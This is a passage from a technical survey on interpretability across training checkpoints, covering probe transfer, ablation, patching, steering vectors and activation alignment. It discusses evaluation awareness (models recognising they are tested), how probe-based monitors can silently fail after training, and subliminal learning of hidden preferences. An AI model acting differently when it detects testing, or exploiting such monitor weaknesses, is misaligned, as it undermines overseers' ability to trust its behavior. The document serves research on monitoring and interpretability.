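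A probe's AUROC can stay steady across checkpoints even when its cutoff stops working, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If training adds the same vector c to every activation, every score shifts by w·c, where w is the probe's weight vector. The ranking stays the same, but more or fewer prompts cross the cutoff. At their default cutoff, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a second set of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68 percent in the reasoning models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) removes such shifts by standardizing each checkpoint's activations with their own means and standard deviations before applying a probe from another checkpoint, so that the comparison tests only the probe's direction.

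Duan's probes may have failed so much more often partly because of where they read activations. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model's answer begins. When Laubrock swapped activations between base and fine-tuned models, swaps at positions after the text transferred the change in the models' judgments from the middle layers onward, but swaps within the text did not. Post-training may therefore disrupt a probe more at the end of a prompt than within it.

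Whether a probe still works at a later checkpoint also depends on the property it detects. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) took probes trained to separate true from false statements in the base version of Llama 3.1 and applied them to two post-trained versions. Across six datasets, their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the later models. The refusal direction, however, had very low cosine similarity between the base model and the post-trained ones. Some of that difference may arise because the paper selected the most effective layer and token position for each refusal direction. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that findings about truth also hold for a disposition such as refusal.

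### Predicting success at later checkpoints

Probes can also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it writes anything. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They sampled eight answers to each question from six benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers. AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks questions that the model gets right at least half the time above the rest.

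A probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final base model. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the final model, about 0.03 higher than the one trained more than a million steps earlier. Results were similar on Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, where an early probe scored 0.743 on the last checkpoint and a probe trained on that checkpoint scored 0.786.

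Each of these probes is a small transformer that receives the activations of every layer. A linear probe scored only 0.58 even on the checkpoint where Liu and colleagues trained it. A third kind of probe, which learns a LoRA correction to the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 on the final model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between a model's activations and its success is an invariant property of the architecture. A more modest explanation is that the same questions stay hard throughout training. A probe that detects difficult questions will rank them well at any checkpoint, even if the model's way of solving them has changed. The small transformer is well suited to this because its input includes the word vectors from before the first layer.

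Their stress test supports the second explanation. They added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000, which damaged the model without changing the questions. At the higher noise level, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the probe predicted a fall only from 0.516 to 0.456. Its AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe's predictions reflected some of the damage, but its ranking seems to depend largely on the questions. A classifier given only the question text would show how much the ranking depends on them, but they report only a linear probe and the model's loss as baselines.

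### What a failed probe implies about the behavior

When a frozen probe for "plural" fails at a later checkpoint, the rule it learned no longer fits the activations at that layer and token. Anyone using the probe as a monitor then has enough reason to refit or repair it. But the failure is weak evidence that training changed how the model makes verbs agree, because a rotation of the representation would also break the probe.

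A frozen probe can also keep working after the model's mechanism has changed, so it is just as easy to misread its success as evidence that nothing changed. Like a refitted probe, it can still work after a different head takes over, provided the new head writes in the old direction. It can also still work after later layers have stopped using that direction.

The evidence that the mechanism was rebuilt is stronger if the refitted probe also fails while the model still chooses the right verb. The model must then be using information that the probe cannot decode at that token and layer. But the information may only have moved to a neighboring token or a different layer, and the algorithm may be the same.

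## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

A probe is a separate classifier, so a high score shows that information can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in activations that have no influence on the model's behavior.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe can read, researchers alter that information inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Almost any internal change does some damage, so every test also needs a control change of similar size that leaves the information intact.

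### Four tests for use

Subspace ablation removes the directions that a probe has found. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

For example, removing the single direction (1, 0) changes the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1). The control removes the same number of random directions at the same layer.

A probe can perform significantly better than chance and still find a direction that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablation tests in three models, on a direction linked to capitulation (a model giving up its answer). Ablation had no effect in the two models where the probe scored 0.632 and 0.710, though even the lower score was statistically significant. In the third model, where the probe scored 0.778, ablation reduced the rate of changed answers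 by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a probe score above which ablation has an effect.

Amnesic probing trains a linear probe for a property, removes the probe's directions from the model's representation, and repeats this until new probes do little better than guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how well BERT still predicted words after this removal. Probes had detected the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage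 to word prediction.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. If word prediction recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. An attention head's weights are proportional to e raised to the scores, so the blocked position gets zero weight and the head redistributes its attention over the other positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) applied this to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last position from attending to the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

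The control for a knockout blocks a random connection or, better, a comparable one that should not matter. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes two controls for knocking out the connections between a cultural item and its associated identity. One blocks the connections to an identity not associated with the item, and the other applies the original knockout in randomly chosen heads.

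Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model computed on another prompt. Researchers might save the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and insert it into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the model now prefers "are", that activation was sufficient to carry the subject's number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from a working prompt into a corrupted one shows what is sufficient to restore a behavior, while patching in the opposite direction shows what is necessary to maintain it.

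Choosing two prompts that differ in only one respect controls for everything they share. Another control is to patch from a sentence with the same subject number, such as "The door to the cabinet", which changes the activation but shouldn't change the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' scores, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair, because a corrupted run often strongly favors the wrong answer before patching.

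### Brackets: decodable early, but is it used?

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied ablation, knockout and patching to small models trained on strings of nested brackets. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which here runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the nesting. Both can be calculated exactly from the string, so the researchers could check their probes against the true values.

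The models had two layers with one attention head each. The basic version of the task used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, which counts only brackets that close at least 10 positions after they open. Their basic models scored 98 percent or more.

Probes could decode depth and distance early in training, and the depth probe leveled off by step 5,000 of 500,000. But the correlation between predicted and true values was only 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, and the distance probe's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average.

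Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in harder versions of the task. For distance, the researchers varied the number of directions they removed from a residual stream 64 numbers wide:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
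| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight directions barely hurt the model. Removing 16 or 32 hurt it considerably, but removing random directions did even more harm, so the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of losing distance information from general damage.

Attention knockout had a far larger effect. On the harder versions of the task, blocking a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. However, the control isn't closely matched, because the connection to the matching bracket carried about 98 percent of the head's attention, so blocking a random one usually removed very little.

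Patching pointed to the same step. Restoring the activation at the closing bracket never repaired the answer before the second layer's attention and always repaired it afterward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture guarantees the perfect score afterward, since the rest of the computation repeats the uncorrupted run. The complete failure before that point is the informative result, because it means the first layer had not brought the needed information to the closing bracket.

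The directions that the probes found help the model route attention, even though removing a few of them from the residual stream hardly affected accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight of these directions from the attention heads' queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78. It fell by 0.89 when they removed 32.

The likely explanation is that the ablation came too late to affect attention. They trained the probes on the output of the final block, and if they also ablated the directions there, the model had already computed attention. It is unclear how specific the effect on routing is, because they report no random control for the query and key test.

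They also trained the same small architecture on subject-verb agreement. In three of four runs, blocking the connection from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth run relied partly on the first layer and failed only when they blocked the connection in both layers. One of the bracket models also did this step in its first layer. A knockout designed for one run can therefore miss the mechanism in another, and the same could happen between checkpoints if the mechanism moves.

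### Answers that the model holds but does not give

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though a probe can find the right one in its activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied this with lists of arbitrary word pairs like "pilot: paint". Each prompt gave eight pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the nouns. Because they drew new pairs for every prompt, the model could not answer from memory.

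Probes identified the right word on about 32 percent of the questions that the models got wrong, averaged over 14 models. Random guessing among the eight listed words would be right 12.5 percent of the time. To check that the probes weren't just detecting which words were present, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. In 15 of 16 models, the probe's answer followed the question more often than chance.

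They then steered the model toward the probe's answer by adding a vector that pointed from the average activation for the word the model had chosen to the average activation for the word the probe had chosen. When the two agreed, they added nothing. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average, without using the correct labels. A random vector of the same length corrected between 2 and 18 percent of errors.

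Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated these measurements on checkpoints, using six pairs per prompt in the Pythia tests. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the probe was right on 23 percent of the model's errors at both step 1,000 and step 8,000, 51 percent at step 32,000 and 83 percent at the end of training. Steering toward the probe's answer corrected 1.9 percent of the errors early in training and 66.8 percent at the end.

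Counting only corrected errors leaves out the right answers that steering makes wrong. Over all questions, steering at step 8,000 slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.255 to 0.238. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

The growth in repairs could mean that the probe chose better targets or that the model responded more strongly to steering. To help separate these, Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered toward the correct answer (the "oracle" target) and in a random direction:

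| Model and step | Errors | Repaired, oracle | Repaired, probe | Repaired, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.4 billion, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 1.4 billion, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| 6.9 billion, step 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| 6.9 billion, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| 6.9 billion, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

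At step 1,000, the smaller model barely responded even to the oracle. By step 8,000, the oracle repaired 80 percent of the model's errors, while the probe's target repaired 19 percent. Ravulapalli and Chadha say these totals cannot explain why the probe's repairs grew, because nobody recorded which targets were right on which errors.

The totals still give a lower bound on how often the probe's target was wrong. The oracle and probe interventions are identical whenever the probe picks the right word, so the gap between them can come only from errors where it picked the wrong one. Those must have been at least 61 percent of the errors at step 8,000. This fits the separate measurement above, in which the probe was right on only 23 percent of errors at that step and 83 percent at the end. Better targets probably explain much of the later growth in the smaller model, but in the larger one the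 response to the oracle also nearly doubled after step 8,000.

These results don't establish that the unmodified model uses the direction. Steering shows only that changing the activations at this point in the network can change the answer.

### Has the output lost the information?

When a probe succeeds on the model's errors, it is tempting to conclude that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the final activation is simply Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2:

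| Correct answer Z | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activation is right in all of those cases. The scores also contain the answer, since the score for 1 is −2 for one value of Z and −1 for the other. But the model picks the option with the highest score, and the score for 0 is always higher than the score for 1.

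A fair comparison therefore pits a decoder trained on the final activation against a decoder trained on the scores, not against the model's choice. Write R for the final activation, S for the scores and H for the uncertainty that remains about Z. The model computes S from R, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S).

The difference between the two sides is the amount of information lost. With ideal decoders, it equals the difference between their average log losses, where the log loss is −log p when a decoder assigns probability p to the correct answer. If the activation decoder did reliably better on the same held-out questions, that would be evidence that information was lost.

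Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, using the questions it got wrong. At the final checkpoint, the two decoders' losses differed by only 0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.179 to 0.162. At step 1,000, the score decoder's loss was lower by 1.8. Ideal decoders could not produce that result, because the scores can't contain more information about Z than the activation they come from. The fitted decoders were therefore far from ideal. They had only 20 training examples per answer, and the activation decoder had far more parameters to fit. The comparison gives no evidence of information loss, but it couldn't have detected a small one.

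Post-training changed both the answers and the probe scores. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut recall errors from 194 to 58 per 400 questions, while probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Olmo 3's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510 during reinforcement learning on code. Both the frozen and the refitted probe mentioned earlier lost accuracy during this training, but another held-out probe showed no clear trend, so it is uncertain whether the information became harder to read. These figures do not show whether either model came to use the information more or less.

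Ravulapalli and Chadha list gaps in the record behind these results. The code that produced the OLMo 2 pretraining curves is missing, so nobody can check how the probes' layers were chosen. The public release doesn't include the files behind the repair counts, the post-training results and the decoder comparison. Independent researchers can't yet reproduce those parts.

### When ablation misses real use

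A model may still use information even if ablating it has no effect beyond that of a control. One reason is that the removal method can do too much damage for the comparison to be informative. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for grammatical relations between words. The original method took 779 projections to remove these relations, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 9 percent, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 5 percent. By the usual rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses the relations, because removing them did no more damage than the random projections.

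They then used a gentler method based on class means, which needed only 41 projections. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79 percent, while the random control left it at 94 percent. So BERT does use grammatical relations, and the damage from the original method had hidden this.

Redundancy can also hide the model's use of information. If either of two heads can supply the subject's number, removing one doesn't change the behavior. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching a head's clean activations into a corrupted run, where restoring either head is enough to bring the behavior back. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one isn't enough, but removing either one disrupts the behavior.

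Some components seem to contribute only when others fail. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named the effect in which knocking out one attention layer makes another contribute more. In a well-known example, a task about who receives a drink, three heads in GPT-2 small normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

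To address this, they measure each remaining head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage. The AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

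Compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many of the later heads in Pythia-1B, but ablating those heads still had a small, noticeable effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that these components already oppose the main one in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. In their formula, a component's contribution to the answer is

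own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main component's signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after ablation. It looks like a rescuer, but its rule hasn't changed. Of 81 components they tested across four chat models, 68 had a measurable slope γ, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They had selected components tied to words for truth and falsehood, so other tasks may have a different balance.

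On this account, setting an activation to zero or to its average produces a λ that depends on the data, so the same ablation procedure could remove different amounts of signal at two checkpoints. Also, if a backup grows between checkpoints, ablating the original head will have less effect even if that head works as before. A shrinking ablation effect is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism has moved.

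Ablation and patching can also create activations that never occur on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Otherwise, it may break an unrelated computation, which makes the removed information look important when it isn't. It may also activate a pathway that real text never activates, and if that pathway happens to produce the right answer, the information looks unnecessary.

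Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the altered activation was from natural ones did not detect these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing.

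A better check was to rerun the model with later neurons kept within their usual ranges and see whether the answer stayed the same. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but much less reliably when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for work on Pythia, but Liu and Chen did not track the models through training, so the figure may not hold at early checkpoints.

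## Does a steering direction keep working as training continues?

Repeating a steering experiment at several checkpoints can show whether training has changed how the model responds to the added vector.

### Making and adding a direction

Researchers usually start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 such pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, and averaged the 16 differences. They then scaled the average to length 1 to get the direction v.

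To steer the model, they replaced each activation h at one layer with

h′ = h + αmv,

where m is the average length of an activation at that layer and α is the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Negative values push toward "evaluator" and positive values toward "real user".

The factor m matters because activations can grow or shrink during training. Adding a vector of length 5 strongly changes activations of length 10 but has a much smaller effect on activations of length 50. Researchers also have to measure m the same way at every checkpoint. Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, including the padding that makes prompts in a batch equally long, so their steering strengths depend slightly on prompt length.

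The layer, the token positions and the scoring must also stay the same across checkpoints. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how clearly a model's text mentions being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. The judge scored 0.5 percent of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model's answers above zero, and 3.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning. When the same judge used a looser scale from 0 to 100, the figures were 9 and 67 percent. With the looser instructions, it gave high scores to reasoning about an assigned role, such as a reminder to stay in character. A change in scoring between checkpoints could therefore look like a large change in the model.

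### Refinding a direction or carrying it forward

Researchers can find a new steering direction at each checkpoint, which tests whether the model still has a direction that works, or reuse an earlier one unchanged, which tests whether that particular direction still works. They have the same choice with a probe, which they can refit or freeze.

A failed transfer is uninformative if no direction would have worked at the later checkpoint, so *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) scores a transferred direction only where a newly made one has a clear effect. Transfer can also be partial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematics in instruction-tuned or mathematical versions of base models, then applied them to the base models. This produced 28 to 74 percent of the improvement from vectors trained on the base models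 themselves.

Comparing the directions themselves across checkpoints requires an estimate of how much a direction varies with the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recomputing a refusal direction 100 times, each time from a small random sample of prompts. The results had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction, and none fell below 0.90. A similarity of 0.95 between checkpoints might therefore reflect only the choice of prompts.

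### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

Heidari and colleagues made a steering direction at each of four stages of Olmo 3: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and the final reasoning model, called Think. The three post-trained directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (angles of less than 4 degrees). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-weight model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32-billion-weight model (about 34 degrees).

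As a probe, the direction separated real user conversations from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. It already did so in the base models, improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested followed a different course. The table gives the share of answers to MASK prompts that scored above zero, out of 3,000 per model:

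| Stage | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimization | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

They also summarize separate measurements of spoken evaluation awareness in Olmo 3, which found almost none during pretraining, a large increase after supervised fine-tuning, a drop after preference optimization, and another rise during reinforcement learning. The smaller model in the table follows this pattern, but the larger one shows no drop. Different prompts and judges may explain the disagreement. Either way, the models' tendency to mention tests changed during post-training while the direction stayed almost fixed.

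The probe also poorly predicts which answers will mention a test. Across all layers of six models, the rank correlation between probe and judge scores stayed below 0.19. That is less weak than it sounds, because when only 3 percent of answers score above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them first would reach only about 0.3. Random directions are a more informative comparison, and in four of the six models the probe's best correlation was below that baseline. In the smaller Olmo model, it was 0.16, against a baseline of 0.12.

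Steering toward "evaluator" nevertheless made the models mention tests more often. In the 7-billion-weight model, the largest increase in the average judge score grew from stage to stage and reached about 0.7 in Think. The abstract describes this growth as general, but in the larger model the base version responded most. The effect was weaker in the next two stages and partly recovered in Think, where the largest increase was about 0.2.

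These peaks come from a search over many layers and strengths, and the random-direction controls cover the probe but not the steering. Steering equally hard toward "real user" is a partial substitute for a random-direction control. It raised the scores less, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### How an unchanged direction can acquire a changed effect

The smaller model's response to steering grew after supervised fine-tuning, although its direction hardly changed. This is possible because the layers before the intervention determine how activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, and therefore determine v, while the layers after it determine the effect of adding v.

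Let f(h) be the model's tendency to mention a test, given the activation h. For a small push,

f(h + αmv) − f(h) ≈ αm(g·v),

where g is the gradient of f, which lists how strongly f responds to each number in h. Suppose v is (1, 0) at two checkpoints, while g changes from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.5). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1, but the effect of steering has quadrupled. The pushes in these experiments are often too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the same reasoning applies.

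A high cosine similarity between checkpoints shows that the model still distinguishes the prompts in the same way at that layer, but the rest of the model may no longer use that distinction in the same way. A developer who tested a steering direction after supervised fine-tuning would therefore have to test its strength and side effects again after reinforcement learning.

### Character traits through pretraining

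Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for traits such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which don't follow instructions reliably. They described a character called Alex as either cruel or kind and let the model continue a story about what Alex would do. A judge removed continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the remaining cruel and kind continuations.

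They did this for four traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Vectors found anew at each checkpoint could steer that checkpoint after only 0.22 percent of training. The "evil" vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" one barely worked even at the end of pretraining. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) also reports that concepts become steerable at different times, based on two other series of checkpoints. But failing to find a persona vector doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text about the trait.

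Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the vectors to the finished chat model. Even the earliest ones worked, although their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. A vector with similarity 0.3 has a component along the later direction equal to 30 percent of its length, and the rest of the vector is at right angles to that direction. If only that component mattered, the earlier vector would act like the later one at 30 percent strength. This could explain their finding that vectors from later checkpoints had larger effects, though it is not the only possible explanation.

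Vectors for the same behavior can have low similarity even when they come from the same model. Three "evil" vectors made at the final pretraining checkpoint, from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, all had similarities below 0.5 with each other, yet steering with each one raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100. The wording of the prompts must therefore stay the same across checkpoints, or the effect of changing it could be mistaken for a change in the representation.

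The carried vectors also give a clearer example of a changed effect, because each vector is the same at every stage. Their effect fell mainly after preference optimization and only slightly further after reinforcement learning. For "evil", the effect seemed to rise after supervised fine-tuning, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models. Easier extraction cannot explain a rise in the carried vectors' effect, because those vectors were all extracted from base checkpoints. The switch to chat-formatted prompts at that stage may have contributed.

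They conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The experiment supports only the claim that the chat model still responds to directions from early pretraining. It doesn't show that the chat model uses those directions when it behaves badly without steering. Vectors carried over from pretraining generally had larger effects on the chat version of Apertus than on that of Olmo 3, but Apertus's "evil" vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

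### Predicting what fine-tuning will change

A direction can also help predict a change before training begins. Before preference optimization, researchers can run each pair of chosen and rejected responses through the model and subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's, which gives a vector d for each pair. If v is the direction for a value such as "mental health sensitivity", the average of d·v over the dataset estimates how strongly the data favors that value.

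In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used this method to predict how preference optimization would change the values that Olmo 3 expresses. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and the value directions probably captured this general tendency more than they distinguished between individual values.

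*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies the method to more models and describes a case where it failed. In one dataset, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer. Training made it less safe, because even the chosen responses were less safe than what the model would have written on its own. The method missed this because it compares only the two responses in the data and doesn't consider the model's own responses before training.

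Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines why the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests after preference optimization when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers collected responses from before and after this training and ran both sets through the earlier checkpoint to avoid comparing the coordinates of two checkpoints. Adding the resulting direction to the earlier model's activations made it comply too, but only when the formatting instruction was present.

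They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by their similarity to the direction and repeated the training without the 30,000 most similar pairs. Harmful responses fell by 63 percent. When they instead kept those pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected labels, harmful responses fell by 78 percent. They had therefore used the direction to find training data that helped cause the change.

### Following a direction during fine-tuning

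In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction across checkpoints as a model learned it. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on those numbers. The student also came to prefer cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

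The teacher's direction v is the average change that the instruction causes in its activations. At training step n, let Δₙ be the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. Blank and colleagues tracked

EASₙ = cos(v, Δₙ),

which they call empirical activation similarity, averaged over all layers. It rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps. For students trained on numbers from a teacher without the special instruction, it stayed around 0.1.

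A rising curve does not guarantee a change in behavior. When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with a random vector, the student learned that vector too, without acquiring a recognizable trait. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the shift, so a very small change can score as high as a large one. These students were trained with LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect on activations was weaker and less consistent, and the students did not pick up the preference. The method may therefore be less informative about ordinary post-training, which usually updates every weight.

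The average difference between two checkpoints can serve as a steering vector. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) computed this difference for the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and added it to the base model at one layer. The base model's rate of caving, or giving in to cues in the prompt, rose from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of about the same length left it at 0.18. The subtraction only makes sense if both checkpoints use nearly the same coordinates. If training rotated them, the difference would reflect the rotation as well as the behavior.

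### Why steering fails or misleads

The average of many activation differences may not be close to any of them. If half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), whose cosine similarity with each is only 0.32. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 kinds of behavior in a Llama 2 chat model. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the steering direction separated the two groups of examples well. Even a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. If steering becomes stronger between checkpoints, researchers should check whether the differences have also become more consistent.

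A direction can also represent a concept accurately and still have no effect at the layer where researchers add it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in the middle layers but aligned with the model's output only in later layers, and steering worked only in those later layers. A steering failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

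Strong steering can also damage the text. Qwen3-32B began to return empty answers at a strength of 0.8, so Heidari and colleagues excluded those settings. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tripling the strength reduced accuracy without increasing caving. An average score can hide such damage, so researchers need to measure coherence separately at each checkpoint.

Steering may produce a behavior through a mechanism that the unmodified model does not use. Heidari and colleagues could make models talk about tests by adding the direction, but its variation without steering barely predicted when the models did so on their own. The added vector may have triggered these remarks through an unusual mechanism, much as some interventions activated the dormant pathways that Liu and Chen planted. Steering toward "real user" could have tested this by suppressing the remarks, but the unsteered models made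 so few that there was almost nothing to suppress.

Blank and colleagues studied a behavior common enough for such a test. They reset the student's activations along the learned direction to the original model's values and left everything else unchanged. This removed more than half of the acquired preference, so the student depended on that direction even without steering.

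## Can the activation spaces of two checkpoints be aligned?

To compare the activation spaces of two checkpoints, researchers run the same texts through both and look for a map from one set of activations to the other.

Suppose researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and record the residual stream, which is d numbers wide, at one layer for n tokens. They get a table A for the earlier checkpoint and a table B for the later one, each with n rows and d columns. Each row of A comes from the same token as the matching row of B. After subtracting the average from each column, they look for a d × d matrix R that brings AR as close as possible to B.

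### The Procrustes map

A Procrustes map may only rotate or reflect, so it preserves all lengths and angles. In symbols, RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A. The error to minimize is then

‖B − AR‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB),

where tr (the trace) adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible.

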